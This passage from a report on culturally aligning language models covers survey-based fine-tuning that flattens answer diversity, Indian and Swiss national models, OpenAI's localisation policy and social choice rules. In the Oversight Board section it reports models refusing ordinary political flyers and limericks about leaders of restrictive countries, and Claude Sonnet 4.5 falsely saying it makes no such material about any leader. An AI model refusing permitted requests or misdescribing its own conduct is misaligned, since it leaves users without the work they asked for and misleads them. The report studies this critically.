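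The stronger 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tülu 3 project hardly improved. It scored 62.6 per cent before training, 62.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0 with SCPO's weights but no filtering. With filtering, it scored slightly below its starting score. There may have been little for it to learn, since models in the Meta experiment also learned little about values from PRISM's original replies. The data were also in English, so they may miss preferences that Chileans or Mexicans have when they write in Spanish.

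The weights reduce the influence of choices that strongly contradict the general model, because Oh and colleagues reason that such choices are more likely to be mistakes or extreme opinions. This is sometimes true, but a conviction that sharply separates one population from the rest of the world would look the same, so the method learns least from the largest differences. Some way of limiting the influence of disagreements was clearly necessary, since accuracy with the OpenAssistant model dropped to 46.9 per cent, worse than guessing, when Oh and colleagues kept only the disagreements and left out the weights.

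### Better scores and fewer answers

The studies so far judged training mainly by how well a model's answers matched people's. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, also measured how much the answers still varied. They ran SFT on six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using WVS answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China, Bolivia and the United States. Each prompt described a real respondent by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

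Each model received two scores, alignment and diversity. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people described. Diversity is the average difference between the model's answers for people from different countries. On ordered scales, both scores account for how far apart the answers are, so neighbouring answers on a four-point scale count as two-thirds similar.

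Alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity fell sharply, as shown in the last two columns of the table, which give the average number of different answers that a model chose per question.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Answers used before | Answers used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
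| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | – | 3.6 | – |

After training, Qwen2.5 flattened cultural differences, giving almost everyone the same answer to most questions, whether the prompt described a Jordanian or a New Zealander. Leaving the American and Australian answers out of the training data made little difference, with diversity scores between 0.5 and 10.6.

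The models mostly settled on popular answers. Before training, they picked the most common human answer about 40 per cent of the time, and afterwards 48 to 58 per cent. The people gave that answer 50 per cent of the time.

In some cases, though, the models settled on a less common answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 per cent of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "not very much". Zhang, Xu and Zhang describe this as a retreat to a safe middle option close to most people's views. That doesn't fully explain it, because "somewhat" would have received a higher alignment score. The training sample may be the reason. The researchers deliberately chose varied answers for it, so its most common answer could differ from the population's.

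The sample was also small. The 24,324 training examples came from only 20 people per country, with each question worded three ways. Twenty people are too few to show how region, sex, age, class, education and marital status each affect opinion in a country, let alone in combination. With so little data, ignoring most of the description may be close to the best a model can do.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest a deeper cause. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions whose changes are "low-rank", meaning that a few independent directions account for most of them. Describing 14 countries with only two numbers each would similarly capture the largest differences between them but lose the subtler ones. The researchers propose that fine-tuning confines a model's representation of culture to a similarly narrow space.

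As evidence, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer of the models for every question. In most cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons active before training were still on the list afterwards, and too few new ones appeared to replace them. This fits the theory, but a model that gives everyone the same answer would probably show less varied activity whatever the cause. A count of active neurons is also only a rough measure of rank. The researchers say they have not established causation.

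### Why the usual score favours one answer

Even without any limit on what a network can represent, the usual way of scoring alignment would favour flattening. Suppose 60 per cent of a population answers yes to a question and 40 per cent answers no, and nothing in the prompt reveals which side a person is on. If a model says yes with probability q, its chance of matching a randomly chosen respondent is

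0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

As with the replies to the grieving user, a model that copies the population's proportions scores 52 per cent, and one that always sides with the majority scores 60. The score keeps rising as the model's answers shift from the real distribution towards the majority, until the minority's answers disappear. Here, though, the aim is to represent a population, and a model that does so accurately gets a lower score.

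*Aligned but Flattened* gives real respondents an alignment score of 100 only because it compares each person's answers with those same answers. Their diversity score of 37.9 means that two people from different countries are on average about 62 per cent similar. Two people from the same country are probably only somewhat more alike, since most variation in values lies within countries. One tuned version of Mistral scored about 70 for alignment, so it may well have matched a typical respondent better than another person from the same country would.

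In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) compared models with this kind of shortcut on six WVS questions, using respondents from 12 countries. Always giving the most common answer to each question was right 52.6 per cent of the time, and always giving the most common answer in each country was right 63.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was the most accurate of 11 models without survey training, at 52.8 per cent. The best of five models that Ziaei trained on survey answers reached 57.9 per cent.

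None of them beat a list that gives one answer per country for each question. The list had an unfair advantage because Ziaei took it from the test answers. But it contains no disagreement within countries, so this kind of accuracy is poor evidence that a model has learned what different people think.

### Was the lost variety cultural?

Losing diversity is a cultural loss only if the diversity reflected real differences. A model that answered at random would seem very diverse, but training it to give sensible answers would be an improvement.

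Some of the untuned models' variety looks like noise. Among the six models in *Aligned but Flattened*, those with more diverse answers had lower alignment before training (a correlation of −0.91). The correlation alone doesn't prove that the variety is noise, because it covers only six models and the alignment score would also penalise variety that faithfully reflects the population.

In a more informative test, reported in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters how people in a given country would answer World Values Survey questions. They then replaced the country's name with that of a random country. If the models had useful information about each country, the wrong name should have made their predictions much worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, average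 accuracy fell by at most 0.014, and for one model it rose slightly. Any differences the models predicted between countries therefore rarely matched the real ones.

A model's answers can also vary too much to be realistic. Before any instruction training, Llama 3.1 70B's answers in Ziaei's test varied 22 per cent more than people's.

The fall in Qwen2.5's diversity from 31 to 5 probably overstates how much cultural information the model lost. The result is still harmful, because people in the 14 countries differ, and a model that gives them all the same answer misrepresents most of them, whether or not it did better before.

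Training also reduced alignment with some people in absolute terms. Zhang, Xu and Zhang looked at the Nigerian respondents whom each model matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, alignment with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6 for Qwen2.5 and from 50.4 to 42.5 for Llama 3.1, but rose for three of the other models. When the training data left out the United States and Australia, it fell for all six models.

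### Can training keep the spread?

Part of the flattening could come from how the researchers recorded the answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang set the temperature to zero, so a model always gave its most probable answer. SFT, however, doesn't necessarily teach a model to be certain. If 60 per cent of the training answers to the same prompt are yes, the average loss is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of answering yes. This is smallest when p is exactly 0.6. A model could therefore learn the true 60/40 split and still answer yes every time at temperature zero.

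Ziaei checked for this with two models trained on survey answers with DPO. One was Tülu 3 70B, an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1. The prompts described each respondent in about 60 words, including their religion, their trust in others and their position on the Inglehart–Welzel axes. DPO training raised Tülu's accuracy from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, but cut the standard deviation of its answers from 64 to 50 per cent of the human figure.

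Ziaei then raised the temperature to 1, at which a model gives each answer as often as its own probabilities imply. Only 3.7 per cent of the answers changed, and the spread rose only from 50 to 51 per cent. The model had become almost certain of one answer for each description, so sampling could not recover the disagreement. One would expect this from DPO, which tends to exaggerate whatever most people choose. Ziaei didn't repeat the check on a model trained only with SFT, so the SFT-only models in *Aligned but Flattened* may still have some spread that sampling at temperature 1 would reveal.

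The loss of variation was very uneven across countries. The tuned Tülu model kept 70 to 87 per cent of the spread in human answers for the Western countries in the study but only 11 per cent for Nigeria, where its answers were nearly all the same.

The same training helped by another measure. Ziaei also calculated how far the model's answers would have to shift along the scale to reproduce each country's distribution, and this distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55. The answers moved closer to the centre of people's opinions, even as they bunched together. Someone who only needs a rough national average might accept the loss of variety.

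Most of the spread was lost before Ziaei's survey training began. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of Tülu's general instruction training, cut it from 122 to 59 per cent of the human level, while accuracy rose by less than a point. Bhatia and colleagues likewise found that SFT sets most of a model's stances.

One remedy is to train the model on the full distribution of answers. For a question about interest in politics, Cao and colleagues used Andorra's full result, in which the four answers got 15, 29, 28 and 28 per cent. The training penalised the KL divergence between these shares and the model's probabilities, so putting all the probability on the most popular answer incurred a penalty. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty for groups within a country, such as people living in the southern United States.

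Cao and colleagues trained models on answers to 150 questions from 46 countries and tested them on other countries, other questions or both. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average similarity to the real answer distributions rose from 0.61 to 0.82. The trained model still scored 0.79 when the prompt named a random country, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from learning how survey answers are usually distributed, and the rest depended on the country. But a wrong name lowered the score more than twice as much as it had before training, so the model had learned to make some use of the country's name.

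The trained model scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but only about 0.78 on unfamiliar questions. All seven models, trained or not, varied less between countries than people do.

Training a model to match the distribution of human answers doesn't guarantee that its own answers will stay varied. Ziaei also trained Qwen 3.5 9B using GRPO with a reward based on that distribution. Accuracy rose by nine points, but the spread of answers fell from 73 to 21 per cent of the human level, the worst collapse in the study. Mixing the tuned Tülu model's answers with those of a model without the same training raised the spread from 51 to 62 per cent overall but left Nigeria at 36 per cent, and some of the increase may be noise.

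Cao and colleagues trained and scored their models on a single token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Singapore's small models learned to pick the right numbers, but their writing changed little. Similarly, a model that can predict how Andorrans split on a survey question might still write the same condolence message to every grieving Andorran.

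## Do models built or adapted for one country reflect its people?

Developers of a model for one country usually begin with its language, not with its people's survey answers. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fluent but Foreign* that developers typically train the model on large collections of local text and then test whether it can reason, classify and summarise in that language. Recent models still fit this description. Arafa (2026) reports in *Talking your language* that an Abu Dhabi university and the company Inception42 presented Jais 3 in October 2026 as a tool for mastering Arabic dialects.

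Some developers also promise cultural awareness. The makers of Nanda, a Hindi model, said it would "usher in a culturally-aware AI era". Agarwal and colleagues checked whether such claims are true of Indian models.

### Six Indian models

The study compared six models made for Indian users (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six general ones. The Indian models have 7 to 24 billion parameters. Five of the general models are in the same range, and the sixth is the much larger GPT-4o. There were two tests of values and two of everyday practices:

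- the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, each asked 100 times
- 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that Indians and Americans answer differently
- 66 multiple-choice questions about customs, 46 on India and 20 on the United States
- short scenarios about etiquette, 29 of them set in India

On the map, none of the 12 models fell in India's quadrant, which is traditional and survival-oriented. On these ten questions, with no country in the prompt, all six Indian models were further from India than the United States is. Sarvam-M was the closest of the six, but Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built from, was closer.

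For the opinion questions, Agarwal and colleagues calculated which country each model's answers leaned towards:

tilt = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

Sim measures how similar two sets of answers are and equals 1 when they are identical. Suppose India and the United States have a similarity of 0.6 on a question, and a model has a similarity of 0.5 with India and 0.6 with the United States. The model's tilt is (0.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or −0.25, which is a quarter of the way from neutral to fully American. No model had a clear tilt towards India. Sarvam-M's average tilt was −0.22, further towards the United States than Mistral's.

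One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53 per cent of respondents called it somewhat or very good, compared with 17 per cent in the United States. Sarvam-M put 98 per cent of its probability on "very bad", which 63 per cent of Americans and 17 per cent of Indians chose.

This example also shows a weakness in the measure. Indians' answers were spread fairly evenly, and 19 per cent of Indians gave no answer, so a model that puts all its probability on one answer can't resemble them closely. By the study's formula, a model that puts all its probability on military rule being "very bad" tilts towards the United States nearly one and a half times as far as a model that puts it all on "very good" tilts towards India. Tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, so some of the American tilt may come from that concentration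 instead of from American values. The map avoids this problem by using average answers, and it gave much the same result.

### Customs and etiquette

All 12 models did better on questions about American customs than on questions about Indian ones. The American questions may have been easier, so comparing each Indian model with the general model it came from is more informative. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about customs before and after the Indian training.

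| General model → Indian model | Questions on India | Questions on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra 7B | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata 7B | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta 8B | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M 24B | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the Indian questions, and only slightly. The study reports all four changes as statistically significant, but it asked each of the 46 questions 120 times, and repeating a question gives little evidence of how a model would do on others. Sarvam-M's loss of two percentage points amounts to about one question, while Gajendra's loss of 12 points is harder to dismiss.

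The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the Indian models. Their developers often started from a raw model and did their own instruction training, but Agarwal and colleagues compared their models with the original company's instruction-trained versions. Invalid answers counted as wrong, so a model that followed the format poorly would appear to lack knowledge of India.

That can't easily explain the largest drop, though. On etiquette scenarios that named only the country, Mistral was right about India 61 per cent of the time and Sarvam-M 35 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Over the same training, accuracy on American etiquette rose four points, so Sarvam-M could evidently handle the format. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand. Mistral correctly answered that this was unacceptable, but Sarvam-M consistently accepted it.

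### What prompting added

When told to answer as an average person in India, the general models moved about 20 per cent closer to India on the map, but the Indian models moved only 6 per cent closer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training may have made the Indian models more rigid. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 per cent closer, mostly because it moved them towards the United States, which lies between them and India on the map. On the opinion questions, changing the prompt shifted the average tilt by only 0.02 to 0.06.

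These effects are weaker than those Tao and colleagues found with the GPT-4 models or Eren and colleagues found with larger open models. Small models may be poor at using a country's name in a prompt, so the result doesn't show that prompting would fail with a large Indian model.

The researchers also tested prompting in a writing task. They asked 115 Indian participants to write four short texts: one each about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking a boss for a holiday. Some wrote without suggestions. As they typed, the others saw suggestions from GPT-4o, from Sarvam-M, or from Sarvam-M with a system prompt explaining that the user was Indian.

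Without that prompt, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, a typical way to celebrate the American one.

With the prompt, all of the first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite". The finished essays were barely more like those of people who wrote alone. Their average similarity to the unassisted essays was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with Sarvam-M and the prompt. The study doesn't report how similar the unassisted essays were to one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between assisted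 and unassisted writing remained.

Prompting had mixed results, though slightly better ones than the study's summary implies. Adding one sentence to the system prompt changed Sarvam-M's examples from mostly foreign to entirely Indian, which its Indian training had not done. But naming the country changed what the model mentioned more than how it wrote about those things, as in the children's stories that Bhatt and colleagues studied.

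### Why local-language training changed so little

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Westerners wrote most of the pretraining web text, and the Indian material added later was either scarce or translated. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction datasets and added limited amounts of original Hindi text, such as 6,000 how-to articles. A model trained on translated American answers about weddings learns to give American answers in Hindi.

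This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't vary the training data to test it, and one of the models it tested, Krutrim-2, seems to count against it. An Indian company appears to have pretrained Krutrim-2 from scratch, yet the model leans clearly towards American opinion. The explanation could still hold if Krutrim's pretraining text was mostly Western too. DeepSeek's models raise the same doubt, since they come from a Chinese company but were still far from China's published survey scores when the prompt named China.

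The researchers conclude that better alignment probably depends on more high-quality local data. Other experiments suggest that the content of the data matters more than the amount. Cao and colleagues moved models much closer to real survey distributions with answers to only 150 questions, far less data than the text used to train any regional model. Developers of several of the Indian models used translated English answers for SFT, the stage that seems to set most of a model's stances. A developer could add a great deal of Hindi text and still undo its effect during SFT.

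A simpler explanation is that nothing in these models' training rewarded Indian values, so there was little reason to expect the models to reflect them. If so, a country would do better to make its values part of what training rewards.

### A charter for a Swiss model

The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus, an open model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes how its developers sorted prompts into two groups before preference optimisation. For uncontroversial prompts, they used an existing reward model trained on 26 million general preference pairs. For those involving moral, political or cultural values, they wrote a Swiss AI Charter.

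The Charter has 11 articles and draws on neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, read the whole Charter and rated each candidate answer from 1 to 9 on how well it complied, then compared the five best in pairs. The reward for an answer depended on its rank among ten reference answers to the same prompt:

reward = share of the ten reference answers that score no higher

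An answer that matches or beats seven of the ten gets 0.7. Preference optimisation then used these rewards, with the usual KL penalty.

The developers also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article, and about 88 per cent of them passed an attention check. Average agreement was 97.3 per cent, or about 91 per cent when the total includes "neutral" and "unsure" answers. *Apertus* concludes that the Charter captures shared Swiss values.

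The survey does not fully support that claim. Most of the articles cover principles like accuracy, courtesy and preventing harm, which people in Brazil or India would probably support as well, and the survey had no comparison group outside Switzerland. When residents ranked the articles by importance, verified facts and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin. Collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognisably Swiss of the 11, ranked among the lowest.

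The residents also judged the principles, not the model's answers. Qwen, a Chinese company's model, rated whether the answers satisfied the Charter. To check these ratings, the developers had Qwen make good answers progressively worse and confirmed that the scores fell. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that a Swiss person would agree with its ratings on neutrality or federalism.

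Apertus isn't especially accurate about Switzerland either. On the developers' own test of Swiss regional knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60 per cent before instruction training, compared with 69 for Llama 3.1 70B and 73 for Qwen2.5-72B. The smaller Apertus did better for its size, with 62 per cent against 59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Knowledge and values are separate, but a model can't assess a local controversy well if it gets the facts wrong.

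Besides training the model, the developers recommend a system prompt that summarises the Charter. The prompt on LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5* page still instructs the newer version to emphasise consensus-building and federalist principles. Using both training and a prompt makes sense in practice, but it makes it hard to tell how much the training contributed. Having Swiss residents judge the model's answers with and without the prompt would be a fairly easy way to find out.

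People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026 (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*), but weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard for it to compete. This problem is common among national models, and people who can get a more capable foreign model may never use one built to reflect their values.

### ChatGPT for Estonia and the Emirates

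OpenAI offers countries another option, which is to adapt its model. It set out the terms on 6 February 2026 in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, arguing that few countries can develop a frontier model themselves and that most want to adapt the best one available, a process it calls localisation. It says local relevance includes "reflecting cultural norms and values".

The limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI says that in every deployment it will not let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or allow their use for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. When OpenAI itself provides a product like ChatGPT to consumers, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something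 out, each affected response must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing it. Added information must also be labelled.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT.

These rules cover facts in detail but barely address values. Mentioning God in a reply to the grieving user changes more than the tone, but it doesn't change the balance of any facts. The policy's introduction suggests that a localised model should adapt its reply in such a case, but the rules neither permit nor forbid this.

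The policy's main example is Estonia, where the adaptation mostly concerns teaching. OpenAI says it built local curricula and teaching approaches into a version of ChatGPT for students. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the national programme covers all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students, who got access from late January 2026 after parliament changed the law to allow it. Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, describes the student versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as "Socratic" because they use questions to guide students towards a solution instead of supplying it.

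According to an OpenAI newsletter, *The Future Starts in This Room*, the Estonian version has "prompts customized to Estonia teaching and culture", so the flagship example of localisation appears to rest on prompting. Prompting suits this task because a teaching style is much easier to describe in a prompt than a population's values. But it also has its usual weaknesses, such as fading over a long conversation with a student who keeps asking for the answer. OpenAI's programme for countries includes research on how its tools affect learners, but an improvement in learning would not show whether the model reflects Estonian values.

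On the day OpenAI published the policy, Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company, on a ChatGPT fine-tuned for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The model would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI officials told Semafor that it was for the government's own use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

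The claim about the political line comes only from that anonymous source, who described a hope, not a finished feature. If accurate, the claim is hard to reconcile with a rule against changing the balance of facts. But that rule covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and may not apply to a tool for civil servants. Ordinary Emirati users would keep the global ChatGPT, with a notice wherever local law blocks an answer.

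OpenAI's ties with Abu Dhabi have since grown. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes agreements, announced in November, on government services, energy, investment and education. One is a five-year deal with Inception42, the company behind Jais 3. In the first government pilot, a model checks food import applications against regulations, and officials make the final decisions. The article doesn't mention a ChatGPT tuned to the country's political outlook, so it is unclear whether that project went ahead.

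### Government restrictions in global models

A government's preferences can also appear in models that no government commissioned. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested for this in ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

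In March 2026 the researchers asked each model for content such as a protest flyer against a leader or a satirical limerick about one. They asked in English, from an Australian internet address, with a system prompt telling the model to follow the user's instructions exactly. They sent each request five times for each of four targets per place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They collected 13,524 responses, including answers to questions that asked for opinions or for content about violence. A classifier labelled each response as refusal or compliance, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97 per cent of a test sample.

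The models refused 14 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 per cent of requests about the permissive places and 59 per cent about the restrictive ones. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against the leaders of China and Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Llama 4 Maverick refused no requests about the permissive places and 30 per cent about the restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group.

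Comparisons between some of the other models are unreliable because the study's numbers for them conflict. For example, its text says that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but a table shows that it refused 25 per cent of those about Taiwan.

The study doesn't establish why the models refused. Some cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes claimed that it made no such material about any political leader, which was untrue. The models may have learned caution from their training text, or developers may have added it. They may also have refused out of concern for protesters' safety, which would fit the finding that most models refused flyers more often than limericks.

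Taiwan is a democracy with strong protection for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply copy local law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 48 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 8 per cent for the other four permissive places. Perhaps models are more likely to refuse requests connected with a dispute that involves China.

The models did not favor the restrictive governments. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government than a restrictive one. They were less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, but they mostly cited legal and physical danger. A model's refusal to provide a flyer may not reflect disapproval of its content, but the user in Brisbane who asked for it still doesn't get it.

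Governments can also influence the answers that chatbots give in a particular language. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study that American researchers published in *Nature* in May. Asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it is not generally considered one. Asked in Chinese, it said that the answer depends on how you define democracy. The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced, but they found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

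This complicates the case for training on local-language data. More Chinese text would give a model more of what Chinese people think, but also more of what censors allow them to publish.

### A survey, a law and a ministry

A developer who wants a model to "reflect India" or "reflect China" can choose a target from at least three sources, which can conflict.

A survey records what a sample of people say they believe, so it yields a distribution that includes minority views. A law mostly sets boundaries that apply to everyone, however many people disagree with it, and it leaves most everyday requests open, such as how to console the bereaved. A ministry has its own goals, which may be educational, administrative or political, and it can ask for a particular message or manner.

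Military rule shows how far public opinion and a country's constitution can diverge. A model that reflects Indians' survey answers should often call military rule a good idea, but one that follows India's constitution, which provides for elected civilian government, should not. *Fluent but Foreign* counts Sarvam-M's near-certain "very bad" as a failure because the study's target was public opinion, whereas a developer working from the constitution would have counted it as a success. Whether a model should ever override majority opinion on such a question is a separate matter.

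China's law is unusual in requiring values as well as forbidding content. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them from generating content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. The Communist Party's list of these values has 12 entries, including harmony, patriotism and friendship. Many Chinese people surely hold some of them, so the values the law requires overlap with those a survey would find. But the party chose the list, and a survey would also find people who rank the values differently or reject some. A model could comply fully with the rules and still misrepresent how Chinese people feel about divorce or work.

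Legal pressure on what models say also exists outside restrictive states. Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the US Federal Trade Commission asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed policy against companies that train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers. To enforce such a policy, the commission would have to decide what counts as a distortion.

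A ministry's target can differ from what people want without being sinister. Many Estonian students would presumably prefer a chatbot that just gives them the answer, while the education system wants one that makes them work it out. If students chose between candidate responses, preference optimisation could easily remove the chatbot's Socratic manner.

Governments can influence how people answer surveys. Where criticising the ruler is a crime, some people will give an interviewer a safe answer, and a model trained on the survey will learn it. This may matter little for questions about God or family, but on confidence in the government, a model that closely matches the survey could partly be reproducing the official position rather than what people think.

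The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped a response, and to name the place and the restriction. OpenAI's promise to label omissions would meet part of this demand. Labels work best when a law removes something specific. Fine-tuning a model on a ministry's preferences can affect the emphasis of every answer, and there may be no single omission to label.

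## Whose values should count when a population disagrees?

Suppose a developer knew exactly what everyone in a country wanted from a chatbot, and had a model that followed instructions perfectly. People would still want different replies to the same message, and the developer would have to decide whose wishes to follow. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) connects this to the philosopher David Hume's point that facts alone can't establish what ought to be done. Surveys and raters' choices provide facts about what people prefer, but they don't settle how much each person's preference should count.

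A developer could put off the decision by training a model on separate objectives, such as respect for religion and respect for individual choice, without combining them into one score. Spizzirri objects that the decision returns with every answer, because the model has to give one reply. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri also argues that no weights are correct, since values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure. Even readers who doubt this second argument can accept that somebody has to choose a rule.

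### Four ways to choose a reply

Consider the message "I'm struggling with a loss" again. Suppose 70 per cent of users lean secular and 30 per cent are religious, and suppose we could measure how much each group values a reply on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares three fixed replies with two policies that vary the reply.

| What the model sends | Secular group (70%) | Religious group (30%) | Average | Worst-served group |
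|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular reply | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.1 |
| Balanced reply | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Religious reply | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Secular 70% of the time, religious 30%, at random | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Each group's favourite | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If everyone must get the same reply, a developer who maximises the average picks the secular reply, and one who protects the worst-served group picks the balanced reply. Keeping the population's distribution does worse than the balanced reply, both on average and for the worst-served group. Serving each group separately is best for everyone, but it requires information about who is asking.

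The average depends on the groups' sizes. If the secular group fell below 62.5 per cent, the balanced reply would have the higher average. The worst-served rule ignores size, so it would still pick the balanced reply even if only 1 per cent of users were religious. The other 99 per cent would each lose 0.3 so that the religious 1 per cent could each gain 0.5.

The average also assumes that a score of 1.0 means the same for everyone. Real preference data rarely contain scores that are comparable in this way, and most of the difficulties below come from working without them.

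### What voting theory adds

Preference training already amounts to a rule for making collective decisions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose that rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He wanted a rule to work for any set of rankings, to put A above B whenever everyone does, and to order A and B based only on how people order those two. He proved that the only rules meeting all three conditions are those that always copy the same person's ranking. Most practical rules give up the third condition, and they can do so in many different ways.

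Conitzer and colleagues show how much the choice matters with 23 voters and three options:

| Ranking, best first | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Three voting methods pick three different winners from the same 23 people's rankings. A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the method breaks this cycle by dropping the narrowest result, A over B, and B wins.

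*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed. In one proposal, the model randomises instead of breaking such cycles arbitrarily. It uses a maximal lottery, which is a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes. For the 23 voters, the model would give answer A 27 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent and C 9 per cent.

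The maximal lottery mixes answers only when there is a cycle or a tie, so it preserves less disagreement than it appears to. In the example of the grieving user, 70 per cent prefer the secular reply to each of the others, so the lottery selects it every time.

Ordinary reward models, like the Borda count, have the weakness that near-copies of an answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer a religious reply to a secular one, and the developer then adds a second secular reply that everyone finds slightly worse than the first. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the original secular reply now averages 1.45 points per rater and the religious reply 1.10, so the minority's choice wins. Models mostly write secular replies to everyday requests, so near-copies are more likely to be secular. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less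 weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

Raters can also vote tactically. Conitzer and colleagues imagine two people who rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third who thinks it deserves a 3. The third person can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by giving it 0. The median would be 6 either way.

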